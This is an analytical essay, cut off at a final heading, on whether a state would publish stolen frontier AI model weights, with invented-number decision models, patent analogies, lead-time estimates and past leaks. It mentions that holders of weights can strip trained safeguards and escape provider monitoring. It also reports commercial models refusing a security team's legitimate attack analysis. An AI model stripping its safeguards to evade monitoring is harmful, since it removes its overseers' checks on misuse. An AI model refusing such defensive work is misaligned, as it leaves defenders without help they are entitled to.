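# Would a state publish stolen AI model weights to erase a rival's lead?

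## What does it mean for a state to publish stolen weights, and has any state done it?

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns during training. The weights and the code that runs them make up a working model, so anyone who copies the weights of OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude has most of what the company paid to develop. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, therefore guard their weights closely, and governments now see weight theft as a national security issue.

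A state that stole an AI model's weights could put them on the internet for anyone to download, though most discussion of such a theft assumes that the thief would use the model itself. The developer and its home country would then lose an advantage over everyone, not only the thief, and some of the people who downloaded the model might do harm with it. No state is publicly known to have done this, so any view of how likely it is must be inferred from what states would gain and lose and from what they have done with other stolen material.

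### What a thief gets

To run a language model, software converts the user's text into numbers and combines them with the model's weights through a fixed sequence of multiplications and additions. This produces a score for every word or word fragment that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Training is the search for weights that make these scores good, and it is expensive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading closed model at hundreds of millions of dollars. The resulting weights are stored in one or more files, which can be copied like any others.

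In a passage quoted in *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, write that in some cases, though not all, someone who stole a model's weights could use the full model at a tiny fraction of the cost of training it. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models, overstates this a little by treating access to the weights as functionally equivalent to having trained the model.

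The thief needs several things besides the weights, including code that applies them in the right order. Dave Banerjee writes in a short blog post, *Why Steal Model Weights?*, that stolen weights reveal the model's architecture (the plan of its layers and connections) but not much else. A reader replied that even this depends on the file format, because a bare list of numbers reveals less than a file that stores the model as a program object. In practice the thief may not lack much, since Banerjee thinks an intruder who reached the weights would probably have taken many of the developer's technical secrets too.

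Chips are a harder constraint. An illustrative model with one trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized disk (frontier developers rarely disclose the size of their models). Running one copy at a useful speed requires holding all the weights in the memory of specialised chips, which takes at least 25 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Serving millions of users takes many thousands of chips. The thief also needs engineers who can adapt the software to whatever chips it has and keep the system running.

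Even a thief with all of this has only the current model, without the training data or the methods that the developer will use for its next one. But the thief can change how safely the model behaves. According to a joint paper by Microsoft and NVIDIA, covered in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), whoever holds the weights can alter or remove the safeguards trained into a model, and the monitoring that a provider runs on its own servers no longer reaches every user.

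### Keep, share, sell or publish

A state with a stolen model can keep it secret, share it with chosen partners, sell it or publish it. Discussions of model theft usually assume that the state keeps it secret. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* describes a scenario in which Beijing steals models that American companies are still testing and uses them to strengthen China's military and cyber capabilities. Banerjee gives the example of a future OpenAI model, still internal, that speeds up AI research fivefold. A lagging country that stole it could get the same speed-up by running it in its own laboratories.

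Sharing has drawn less attention. For example, a state with good hackers but few advanced chips could give a copy to an ally with large data centres in return for access to the running model.

Selling stolen weights may not be very attractive. Banerjee supposes that another country might pay $100 million or more for frontier weights, but doubts this figure, partly because free models may be only a couple of months behind the frontier. He also assumes that the only buyers would be countries already racing to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most intellectual work). A thief could instead sell access to the model as an online service, but Banerjee thinks that a state such as Russia lacks the chips and the scale to match OpenAI's prices.

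A state needs no chips or customers to publish stolen weights. An intelligence service could upload the file to a peer-to-peer network under the name of an invented hacker group and post the link on a forum. This counts as publication because anyone can download the weights, whereas giving copies to ten friendly governments would be sharing. Publication is also the one choice a state cannot take back. Bengio and colleagues point out that hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can delete their copies, which deters many casual users, but a determined person can still find a copy that someone else has stored or reposted.

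A state that keeps a stolen model to itself for a year can still share, sell or publish it afterwards. Once it publishes the weights, it can no longer sell them, and it gives up exclusivity, the advantage of having a capability that third parties (everyone other than the thief and the victim) lack.

### Open releases, distillation and leaks

Anyone can already download many capable models, known as open-weight models, because their developers chose to release the weights. Bengio and colleagues describe a scale of access that runs from models nobody outside the company can use, through models such as Claude 4 that outsiders reach over the internet, to downloadable models such as Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1, and finally to models released with their training data and code. If a state published a closed model's stolen weights, the model would move to roughly Llama 4's position on this scale.

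The developer would have had no say in the release, though. A company that plans an open release can filter dangerous material out of the training data, let auditors test the model first, or release it to progressively larger groups. A thief would more likely take a model the company had decided to hold back. Bengio and colleagues expect stolen weights to carry risks similar to those of open-weight models, but potentially without any of the mitigations. Anyone who downloaded the file would also have to trust an anonymous source. Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to check a cryptographic signature that ties a model file to its original publisher, and a thief could not supply a genuine one.

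Publishing stolen weights also benefits a state differently from publishing its own. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report on Chinese AI models, concluded that Beijing deliberately backs open-weight distribution to make the rest of the world dependent on Chinese technology. Whether or not this is right, such a strategy depends on the models being Chinese. A state that published a stolen American model would be spreading someone else's product and could not expect the same loyalty from the model's users.

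Distillation is easier to confuse with theft of weights, because American politicians call both stealing. It means training one model on another's outputs so that the first acquires some of the second's abilities. The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* describes an older "teacher" model that trains a newer "student", often at much lower cost than building the same abilities from scratch. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), three American security agencies accused six China-based firms of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale. But the distiller never holds the teacher's weights, has to pay to train the student's own weights, and ends up with an imperfect imitation. Just Security notes in an analysis of such campaigns that it is hard to judge from outside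 how closely the student matches the teacher.

Distillation can still have an effect close to that of publishing the weights. Just Security considers the case in which a company distils a closed model and releases the student openly, which spreads the abilities but not necessarily the original developer's safeguards. The House Homeland Security Committee believes that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. If that is correct, Chinese open releases already do slowly and partially what publishing stolen weights would do at once. The committee belongs to one side of the contest, and the size of the effect is uncertain, but a state that can release distilled models has less need to publish stolen weights.

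An insider's leak can have the same result as publication by a state, but without any government deciding to release the file. In 2023, for example, someone with legitimate access posted Meta's LLaMA. The distinction is less clear when a government is behind the insider. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* recounts Anthropic's warning to investors that people might take jobs there under false identities, or that outsiders might pressure employees to hand over data. If a state directs the insider and then decides to release what he took, the case counts as state publication.

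### Two reasons to publish

The first possible motive is to commoditize the rival's model, which means making it so widely available that its maker can no longer charge much for it or gain an advantage from it. A state that steals a model and keeps it private can at best cancel the rival's lead over itself. The rival is still ahead of third parties and can go on selling to them and bargaining with them. The state would publish the weights to remove that lead as well.

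The other motive is to cause disorder. A state might want criminals, extremists or other hostile groups to have a powerful model with its safeguards removed, expecting the rival to suffer more than it would itself. Or it might mainly want to publicly humiliate a leading company and put the rival's government under pressure to explain how the weights got out.

A state can have both motives at once, but they depend on different users. To commoditize a model, the state needs competent companies and governments to use the stolen copy in place of the original, and they may be reluctant to use stolen property. A few dangerous users could be enough to cause disorder, and they would not care that the model was stolen.

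### The public record

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. They did find reports of other breaches at leading AI companies, including an intrusion into Microsoft's email systems. They also found research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to stop the most capable attackers. Leaks such as LLaMA's do not contradict the finding about theft, because nobody broke in to get the weights.

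No confirmed theft appears to have come to light from then until early December 2026, although concern has grown. On 30 September 2026 Ro Khanna, the Democratic congressman who represents Silicon Valley and the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. Alexandra Alper saw the letters and reported on them for Reuters; the French version of her report is *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*. Khanna asked the companies for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to gain illegal access to their weights, and for details of their defences. He warned that theft by China could wipe out the American lead in AI with a single click, and that theft by a hostile non-state actor could endanger all of humanity. The companies and the Chinese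 embassy in Washington did not immediately respond to Reuters.

Alper's summary of the record is slightly looser than that of Bengio and colleagues. She wrote that few cases are known in which hostile actors may have stolen weights. The two accounts are compatible if those few cases are unconfirmed or include leaks. Khanna's request is perhaps more informative. He is a senior member of the China committee, and if he has to ask the companies what attempts they know of, the public record may well be missing some.

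AI companies are treating the threat of weight theft as real. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed training a new frontier model for more than a month while it strengthened its protection against weight theft, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). The delay was a precaution, and Anthropic did not report that anyone had taken its weights.

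It is fairly safe to say that no state has published stolen frontier weights, because publication would be visible. A state could try to pass off stolen weights as the work of one of its own companies, but Banerjee argues that the original developer could easily recognise its model, for example by training in a hidden response to a secret phrase and then trying the phrase on the published model. The lack of a confirmed theft is only weak evidence that none has occurred, since a competent spy service that stole weights and kept them would leave no public trace. It is therefore much less safe to conclude that states do not want to publish stolen weights, because they may not have stolen any and so may never have faced the choice. If some have stolen weights, they have so far preferred to keep quiet, which would count as real evidence against publication, but nobody outside those governments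 can know whether this has happened.

There is little expert opinion on whether a state would publish stolen weights. Writers on weight security have concentrated on how to prevent theft and what the thief would gain. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that adversaries who steal weights could erase potentially years of technological advantage, and they could do that simply by using the model. Banerjee's post seems to contain the only explicit judgement on whether a state would publish. He thinks it unlikely because of the risks to the state, such as diplomatic damage if it were found out. He thinks it very unlikely that activists would release a stolen model out of a belief in open software. By his own account, he dictated the post in seven minutes and polished it for an hour. No one appears to have argued in print that a state probably would publish,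 but so little has been written on the subject that this doesn't lend his view much support.

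## What does publication take from a rival that theft alone does not?

The developer of the best model leads some competitors by more than others. Suppose a rival's model is 12 months ahead of the thief's own best model and 18 months ahead of anything third parties have. The thief is then 6 months ahead of third parties. The table shows how these leads, in months, change if the thief takes the rival's weights and either keeps them secret or publishes them. The example uses invented numbers and assumes that everyone who gets the weights can run the model.

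| Lead | Before the theft | Stolen and kept secret | Stolen and published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival over thief | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Rival over third parties | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Thief over third parties | 6 | 18 | 0 |

Theft alone already removes the rival's lead over the thief. Publication also removes the rival's lead over third parties, but the thief loses its own lead over them too. In this example, the thief ends up level with countries and companies that were six months behind it before the theft.

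In a contest between two states alone, publication therefore gives the thief nothing. It can help the thief only where third parties' gains hurt the victim more than they hurt the thief. This is possible because a frontier developer earns its money from third parties and spends much of it on the next model, while its government can grant or refuse other countries access. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), a developer that controls access to its model protects its subscription revenue, users' dependence on the product, data on how they use it, and control over the services that others build on the model. A thief that uses its copy in secret takes none of these away.

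### When publishing pays

A state deciding whether to publish has to weigh several things, which a simple inequality can set out. It should publish if

w × L + D > E + H + C

This is a simplification and does not come from the literature. Each term compares publishing the weights with keeping them private.

- L is what the victim loses because third parties catch up. Only the catching up that publication causes counts, so L is small if third parties would soon have had an equally good model anyway.
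- w is how much the thief values each unit of that loss. A thief that cares only about its own income has a w of 0. A thief that counts every unit its rival loses as a unit gained has a w of 1.
- D is the value to the thief of disorder, meaning the damage that dangerous users do to the victim and the victim's public embarrassment.
- E is the exclusivity lost, or what the model was worth to the thief because third parties lacked it. This includes anything an ally would have given for a private copy.
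- H is the harm that stronger third parties do to the thief. It includes blowback, such as criminals using the published model against the thief's own banks, and lost sales for the thief's own AI companies. If the thief also gains something from third parties having the model, that comes off H.
- C is the cost of exposure: what the state would suffer if others established that it had published the weights, multiplied by the chance that they do.

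L and H tend to rise together because they depend on the same third parties. A bank in a neutral country that can run the stolen model for free may stop paying the victim's developer, but it may also stop paying the thief's. The thief gains on balance only if the victim stands to lose more revenue from such customers than the thief does.

### Two states with the same stolen model

Two hypothetical states have each stolen the same weights. One is a close second in AI, with large data centres and engineers who can run the model at scale. The other has good hackers but few chips, so it can run only a handful of copies for its intelligence service. The points in the table are again invented.

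| Term | Close second | State with few chips |
|---|---|---|
| L, victim's loss | 40 | 40 |
| w, weight on that loss | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| D, disorder | 5 | 5 |
| **Gain from publishing** | **25** | **25** |
| E, exclusivity lost | 50 | 5 |
| H, harm from third parties | 8 | 8 |
| C, exposure | 10 | 10 |
| **Cost of publishing** | **68** | **23** |

The close second should keep the weights, and the state with few chips should publish them. Exclusivity is the only term that differs between the two, so it accounts for the different answers. In reality H would probably differ too, because the close second's own AI companies would have to compete with the free model. That would make publishing even less attractive to it.

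Strong enough hostility toward the rival could in principle make up for the lost exclusivity. With these numbers, the close second would publish only if w were above about 1.6, meaning that it would accept losing one and a half points to make its rival lose one. The state with few chips would publish at any w above 0.45.

The second state's decision could easily change, though, because publishing gains it only 2 points more than it gives up. If an ally with spare data centres offered it something worth 10 points for a private copy, E would rise from 5 to 15, and the state should take the offer. A state with little use for a model should therefore publish it only if it has nobody to trade with, or nobody it trusts.

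Waiting may not solve the close second's problem. It could use the model for a year and publish it after training something better, and by then E might have fallen to 5. But third parties would also have made progress, with or without the stolen model, so L would have fallen too. If L had halved to 20, the gain from publishing would be 15 points and the loss would be 23. The argument therefore depends a good deal on how quickly a developer's lead shrinks by itself.

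### Spoiling a rival's patent

Companies sometimes face a similar choice when they compete for a patent. A patent office grants a patent only if the invention is new and not obvious given what is already public. A company that expects to lose the race can publish what it has found so far to raise the standard that the leader's invention must meet. In *Publish or Perish*, Parchomovsky (2000) gives the example of a firm that has designed a computer chip 10% faster than the best on the market. If a competitor publishes a design for a chip that is 5% faster, the first firm's chip may no longer be enough of an improvement to earn a patent.

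Parchomovsky models the race as a dice game between two drug companies. Each roll stands for a round of research and costs $1. A company that rolls well twice can patent the drug and earn $20 as a monopolist, while the loser earns nothing. But if the trailing company has at least one good roll, it can publish and block the patent, and the two then share the market and earn $8 each. When one company has better odds on each roll, the option to publish lowers its average profit from $6.11 to $4.16 and raises the weaker company's from $2.39 to $2.50. When the odds are equal, the option lowers each company's average profit from $2.88 to $2.13.

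Lichtman, Baker and Kraus (2000), in *Strategic Disclosure in the Patent System*, work out when a trailing firm should publish. Their condition is

v > p(1 − α)x

where x is the value of the patent, α is the share of that value that survives the disclosure, p is the trailing firm's chance of overtaking the leader and winning the patent itself, and v is what the firm expects to earn in the part of the market that the disclosure keeps open. Suppose the patent is worth $100 million, disclosure would destroy 60% of its value, and the trailing firm expects to earn $6 million in the open part of the market. It should publish if its chance of winning is below 10%. Above that, it would be destroying a prize that it might win. The same reasoning separates the two states in the example above, since only the close second has a realistic chance of getting ahead by using the model in private.

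Lichtman and his co-authors doubted that trailing firms would publish much in practice. American law then favoured whoever had invented first, and a leader who already had the complete invention in mind could still file for a patent up to a year after a competitor disclosed it. The law changed for applications filed from 16 March 2013 onwards. The patent now goes to the first inventor to file, so a competitor can block it by publishing at any time before the filing date.

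Valentine, Zhang and Zheng (2025), in *Strategic Scientific Disclosure*, found that firms responded to the change in the law by publishing more scientific papers in the technologies where they lagged. The patent office also rejected more of their peers' applications for being obvious or not new. Under the definition in the 2024 working paper, a firm lagged in a technology if the share of its patents in that field was in the bottom quarter among its peers. IBM lagged in aircraft, for example, which made up 0.004% of its patents and 9.4% of Boeing's. The extra publishing came mainly from firms that were short of money. The study could not measure the firms' motives, but it compared lagging with non-lagging fields before and after the change, so it is fairly good evidence that competitors do try to spoil a rival's chances when they are unlikely to win themselves and the rules allow it.

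The parallel with stolen weights is only partial. The trailing drug company publishes partly so that it can sell the drug at all, because the leader's patent would otherwise shut it out. A state that has stolen a model can already use it in secret. A scientific paper can also stop the leader from getting a patent, but after weights are published, the developer can still run its model, charge for it and use it to build the next one. Publishing can therefore help a firm that is behind in a patent race, but it does nothing for a state that has stolen a rival's model.

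Third parties are also a side issue in the patent models. Parchomovsky assumes that two companies share the market after a disclosure, but he concedes in a footnote that anyone, including new entrants, can use the published information, so the real profit may be much lower than $8. Lichtman and his co-authors expect v to be worth little if many firms enter. A state would publish weights precisely to let these other entrants use them, but their access would also account for much of the downside for the state.

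One result from this literature applies better to model weights. Baker and Mezzetti (2005), in *Disclosure as a Strategy in the Patent Race*, argue that disclosure lengthens the race because an invention must then be better to earn a patent. Publishing weights would similarly raise the standard for what a developer can charge for. Once customers can run last month's best model for free, they will pay a premium only for a better one or for the convenience of not running it themselves. The developer would have no clear advantage to sell until it finished its next model. This effect doesn't depend on patent law, because customers would set the higher standard.

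### Threatening to publish

A firm trailing in a patent race may do better by threatening to publish than by publishing. Parchomovsky argues that it can use the threat to make the likely winner grant it a licence, and that this suits both firms because the patent keeps its full value. Lichtman and his co-authors add that the trailing firm risks nothing by bringing the unpublished article to the talks, since it can publish the article if they fail and shred it if they succeed.

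A state could try the same thing with stolen weights, for example by demanding that the victim's government lift sanctions or export controls. The threat would be harder to use than in the patent case. To show that it has the weights, the state must admit to the theft, or at least make it much easier to trace. It can't prove afterwards that it has deleted every copy, so the victim would be making concessions in return for a promise. The victim also has to believe that the state would publish if refused, which is doubtful if the state is a close second and would lose far more than it gained by publishing. Parchomovsky also points out that a firm that pays off one competitor may face threats from others, and a government would have the same worry about other hostile states.

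The leader can preempt a rival by publishing first, which in a patent race protects it from a competitor's disclosure. A developer that learned of the theft could release the model itself, with safeguards and documentation, and leave the thief with nothing to reveal. But it would give up its lead over third parties, which makes sense only if it thinks publication is likely anyway.

### Who gains from a free model

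Some companies profit when another company's product becomes cheap. The software developer Joel Spolsky explained why in *Strategy Letter V* (Joel on Software, 2002). Two products are complements if people use them together, as they do a computer and its operating system. When one gets cheaper, demand for the other rises, so, Spolsky writes, "Smart companies try to commoditize their products' complements." *Laws of Tech*, an essay on the same idea, recounts how personal computers became a commodity and their prices kept falling. People bought more of them, which raised demand for Microsoft's operating system, MS-DOS.

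The complements of an AI model include chips, data centres, electricity and the software that companies build around it. A state whose companies sell these things would gain some business if third parties suddenly had a powerful model for free. In the inequality, this gain is subtracted from H, but it probably does not change many decisions. A state that sells chips and data centres to the world can usually run the stolen model itself, so it would lose a lot by giving up exclusive use of it. A state with few chips would lose less, but it would also have few complements to sell. The extra business would also go to whoever sells the best complements, regardless of who published the weights. If those sellers are in the victim's country, its chip companies would gain while its AI developer lost, and the country as a whole would lose less than the developer.

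The size of L also depends on which third parties gain from the release and by how much. Commey's model helps here, although in it a developer rather than a thief decides whether to release the weights. He assumes that each kind of user would eventually get an adequate substitute by some route, such as building one, stealing one or waiting for an open release. If a user has a constant chance of succeeding at any moment, at a yearly rate λ, the probability that it still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). The capability that an immediate release adds at that date is therefore

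q × e^(−λt)

where q is how useful the model is to that user. Take a software company that would have waited one year on average for an equally good model, and a criminal group that would have waited five. A year after publication, the company has a 37% chance of owing its access to the release, and the criminal group an 82% chance. If both can make equally good use of the model, publication does more than twice as much for the criminals.

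This is a problem for a state that wants to commoditize its rival's model, because the companies and governments best placed to take business from the victim would often have had a good model soon anyway. Publication makes a bigger difference to those with no other way of getting one, but they may be more useful to that state for causing disorder than for competing with the victim.

This order can reverse when one group gets more use out of the model than another, because a group that downloads a model may be unable to run it well. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the open-weight model Kimi K3, recommends running it on at least 64 accelerators (specialised AI chips), which few criminal groups have. Commey gives an example in which a group that finds substitutes quickly still gains more from a release than a slower group, because it gets five times as much use out of the model. A very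 large stolen model might therefore help well-equipped companies more than criminals, at least until someone makes a smaller version.

Commey then uses the model to compare four policies, ranging from controlled access to releasing the weights with minimal restrictions. Minimally restricted release is the closest match to a state stripping out the safeguards before publishing. With his illustrative starting values, it is the worst of the four for society, scoring −1.96 against −1.46 for controlled access. The ranking depends heavily on the values chosen, and minimally restricted release came out best in 6.8% of the 2,048 combinations he tried. But a hostile state would not be trying to maximise everyone's welfare. Commey notes that even a legitimate developer may release too much when doing so undercuts a competitor and the harm from misuse falls on others. A state that publishes stolen weights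 has a stronger form of this incentive, because it can ignore harm in other countries and may even want some of it.

He also mentions two game-theoretic models of openness. One, by Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, is about companies that choose how open to be during a research race. The other, by Landolt and colleagues, is about when to release. He cites no model in which a thief publishes the weights.

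One of Commey's special cases comes close. In it, a hostile state already has an adequate substitute for a model, perhaps because it stole one. Keeping the original closed no longer denies that state the capability, but still denies it to defenders, such as hospitals and volunteer software maintainers, who could use the model to find and fix security flaws. Releasing the model with safeguards is then worthwhile if the benefits to defenders and other users outweigh the added misuse and the harm of being unable to recall the weights. A thief that published the model would also give a copy to these defenders, including those in the victim's country.

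Defenders sometimes need such a copy. After an autonomous agent broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company's security team asked commercial AI models to help analyse the attack, and the models refused because the evidence contained real attack code. The team finished the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines.

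## How much of a developer's lead would published weights remove?

A frontier developer's lead comes from its current model, its training methods and data, its computing power for training and serving models, its customers, and usually a better model in training. If a thief publishes the current model's weights, third parties get most of that model's value but little of the developer's other advantages.

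| Part of the lead | Do published weights transfer it? |
|---|---|
| Current model | Almost wholly, to anyone with enough chips to run it |
| Training methods and data | Partly: they show the architecture, but little of the method and data |
| Computing power | No |
| Customers and products | No, though customers can leave more easily |
| Next model in training | No, unless that is the model the thief took |

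### What others can learn from the weights

In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), RAND researcher Sella Nevo cited estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. He thought stealing the weights would probably save a thief much more, because these figures leave out talent and infrastructure. Publishing the weights would give the same saving to everyone who downloaded them and could run them.

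Building a better model is harder, because the weights contain the result of training and very little about how the developer achieved it. An engineer can read the number and width of a model's layers from the sizes of its tables of numbers, but Nevo cautions that this doesn't always reveal the exact architecture. For example, the sizes alone may not show how many parallel parts each layer is divided into, although an engineer can try plausible numbers until the output makes sense. The weights also don't show which data the developer threw out, how it scored the model's answers during training, or which experiments failed.

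Banerjee suggests one exception. If a company had trained the model on its own internal documents, a thief might learn the company's technical secrets by asking the model. A reader of his post doubted that current models were trained on such documents. Outsiders can't easily check, but a developer that uses its models for its own research has an obvious reason to train them on its own work.

Competitors would probably gain more by using the stolen model to improve their own. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) points out that anyone with the expertise and chips can train published weights further and add new abilities without the developer's oversight. Competitors could also distil the model more effectively if they had its weights. A company that distils a closed model through its online service usually sees only the words the model outputs,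 and the developer can close the company's accounts. OpenAI also hides most of the reasoning its models write before they answer. With the weights, a company could see all of this reasoning and the model's score for every possible next word, and could generate as much training material as its chips allowed.

Publication could therefore also help third parties build their next models. How long this help would last is uncertain. The victim would still have better methods than its competitors, which would presumably improve its next model, but the competitors would start from a much better model than they could have built themselves.

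### How many months publication could remove

Publishing a model's weights would shorten its developer's lead only by the months third parties would otherwise have needed to get an equally good model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026, it estimated that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones on this index by an average of four months since January, compared with three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

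To get the new figure, Epoch took the best open-weight model available on each day and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind had not been significantly better. This test is generous because an open-weight model can pass it while scoring slightly lower. When Epoch required a strictly higher score, the lag rose to six months. The gap in the index averaged eight points. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so eight points equal about seven months of progress.

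Even seven months may be too low an estimate. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on tests with private questions, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones. The index also leaves out models that companies have not released.

If open-weight models lag by G months and a thief publishes a model t months after its release, publication removes roughly

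G − t

months of the victim's lead over third parties, or nothing once t is larger than G. For a model that the developer hasn't released, t is negative. The table gives the result in months for lags of four and seven months.

| Date of publication | Lag of 4 months | Lag of 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months before the planned release | 10 | 13 |
| 3 months before | 7 | 10 |
| Day of release | 4 | 7 |
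| 3 months after | 1 | 4 |
| 6 months after | 0 | 1 |

A state that wanted to commoditize a released model would therefore have only a few months after the release to break in, copy a very large file without being noticed, check that the model works and decide to publish. If it took half a year, people could already get a nearly equivalent model for free.

By then the victim might also have lost its lead over other closed developers. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 topped the index for 352 days from its release in March 2023, but no model since has led for even 100. Seventeen models took the top spot between February 2024 and June 2026, and they typically held it for about seven weeks. These figures make the race look a little closer than it is, because Epoch counts even tiny improvements as a change of leader, including when a company overtakes its own model. OpenAI did this when o1 replaced o1-mini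 in December 2024, and again when GPT-5 replaced o3-pro in August 2025. Still, a customer who wants the best model can often buy it from a different company within a few months.

An unreleased model is a much better target. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview could find software flaws by itself. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that selected partners had already been using it to find and fix flaws ahead of the public release. If someone had published the weights during that period, anyone could have obtained a model that Anthropic was giving only to partners. The table may understate the loss in such a case, because competitors can't distil a model they have no access to and so may need longer to catch up.

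Nevo said in 2024 that a stolen model might put the thief years ahead of where it would otherwise be. For a leading AI state, this is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and never by more than 14. A country without an AI industry is years behind in what it can build, but it can already download models that are only months behind the frontier. The table does not capture Nevo's other point, that a model capable of helping someone do something terrible stays just as dangerous after its developer releases a better one. Within months, publication loses value as a way to commoditize a model, but it may remain useful for causing disorder much longer.

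### Three earlier leaks

The closest precedent for publishing stolen weights is the attack on NovelAI, an American company that sells an online service for writing stories and making anime-style pictures. It launched its picture service on 3 October 2022, for $10 to $25 a month. Three days later, hackers broke into its server and released the model and training code, so anyone with a suitable computer could make the same pictures for free. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (Zhang, Yuan and Xiong, 2023) describes how the model and instructions for using it then spread quickly on Chinese social media. China had no picture service of its own at the time, and its residents had trouble reaching or paying for foreign ones.

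Zhang and his co-authors used the leak to measure how free AI pictures affected the market for human artists. They collected 197,068 orders from Mihuashi, a Chinese website where customers commission artists, and compared anime character portraits, which the model could make, with wallpapers, which it couldn't make well. They report that the leak lowered the average price of portraits by 64%, raised the number of orders by 121% and raised total revenue by 56%. These figures can't all be right, because a 64% lower price and 121% more orders would mean about 20% less revenue. The paper presents coefficients from regressions on logarithms as if they were percentages. Converted properly, they give a 47% fall in price, 235% more orders and 76% more revenue. Even these numbers are rough, because the study compares only two kinds of picture.

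Most of the growth came from people ordering pictures for personal use. Commercial orders changed much less, which the paper attributes to higher standards and possible copyright problems. Artists who joined the site before the leak received 97% of the orders after it. The leak seems to have changed the market in which people used such pictures, but the study did not measure its effect on NovelAI's own sales.

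NovelAI survived the leak. According to an anonymous user guide, *NovelAI Diffusion V3*, the leaked model was the company's first version, and the third came out in November 2023. Ossa, Doğan and colleagues (2024) built the third version on SDXL, a larger open model from Stability AI, as they describe in *Improvements to SDXL in NovelAI Diffusion V3*. In August 2024 NovelAI itself put the first version on Hugging Face as *nai-anime-v1-full*, describing it as its oldest anime model and letting anyone use it for research or personal purposes. The company was still selling subscriptions in June 2026, and its *Frequently Asked Questions* mentioned a fifth version.

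The LLaMA leak had a larger technical effect. Meta announced the model on 24 February 2023 and gave the weights only to researchers who applied. About a week later, someone posted them on 4chan for peer-to-peer download. On 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, free software that could run the smallest version on a laptop. On 13 March, Stanford researchers presented Alpaca, a version they had trained to follow instructions. The training cost less than $600 and used 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. Stanford could have obtained the weights from Meta, but the leak let thousands of hobbyists try training their own versions.

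Meta lost no sales, because it wasn't selling LLaMA. It asked websites to remove copies, and in July 2023 it released a successor, Llama 2, which most companies could use commercially for free. LLaMA was much weaker than GPT-4, which came out 11 days after the leak and led the index for almost a year, until a closed model overtook it. The leak shows how fast volunteers can adapt published weights, but not what happens when the leaked model is the best in the world.

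A model belonging to Mistral, a French AI company, leaked in January 2024, when an anonymous user uploaded a file named Miqu to Hugging Face. Some early testers thought it came close to GPT-4. On 31 January, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that it was an old Mistral model built on Llama 2, and that an employee of one of Mistral's early customers had leaked it. The file was a compressed version that contained a watermark (a hidden mark of origin), which supports Banerjee's view that a developer could recognise its own model. Users soon converted it back into a format suitable for further training and made variants of it. Mistral released a better model, Mistral Large, less than a month after Mensch's confirmation. In June it raised €600 million at a valuation of nearly €6 billion, more than twice its valuation in December.

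None of the three companies suffered obvious lasting damage. A frontier developer might fare worse, since it would have spent far more on the model and would need the revenue to pay for the next one.

### What a free rival did to prices and valuations

The sharpest market reaction to a free model came in January 2025. On 20 January the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that scored close to OpenAI's o1 on many tests. DeepSeek's own service charged $2.19 for a million output tokens (words or word fragments), while OpenAI charged $60 for o1. On 27 January shares in the chip maker Nvidia fell by 17%, erasing nearly $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any American company until then.

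OpenAI released a smaller reasoning model, o3-mini, on 31 January at $4.40 per million tokens and gave free ChatGPT users limited access. It had announced the model in December, so R1 didn't cause the release, but it may have influenced the terms. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the same day that the company would keep making better models but would have less of a lead than in earlier years.

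The losses did not last. OpenAI raised money in March at a valuation of $300 billion, almost twice its valuation the previous October. Nvidia's shares had recovered by the summer, and in July it became the first company worth $4 trillion. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, claim that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. This is surely an exaggeration, but R1's limited use for such work helps explain why the closed developers kept growing. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues consider the newer open-weight models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding tasks that took Anthropic's annual revenue above $65 billion. Anthropic reached that figure while free competitors were a few months behind, which shows that many customers will pay a great deal for a somewhat better model.

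R1 is an imperfect guide to what would happen after a state published stolen weights. Investors were alarmed partly because DeepSeek seemed to have trained its models cheaply, which suggested that the world might need fewer chips. Publishing a stolen model would not suggest this, and chip makers might gain if many companies bought hardware to run it. The developer's own investors would have more to worry about, because they would learn that someone could take a model that had cost hundreds of millions of dollars and give it away, and they might wonder whether it would happen again.

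### Who could use a stolen model legally

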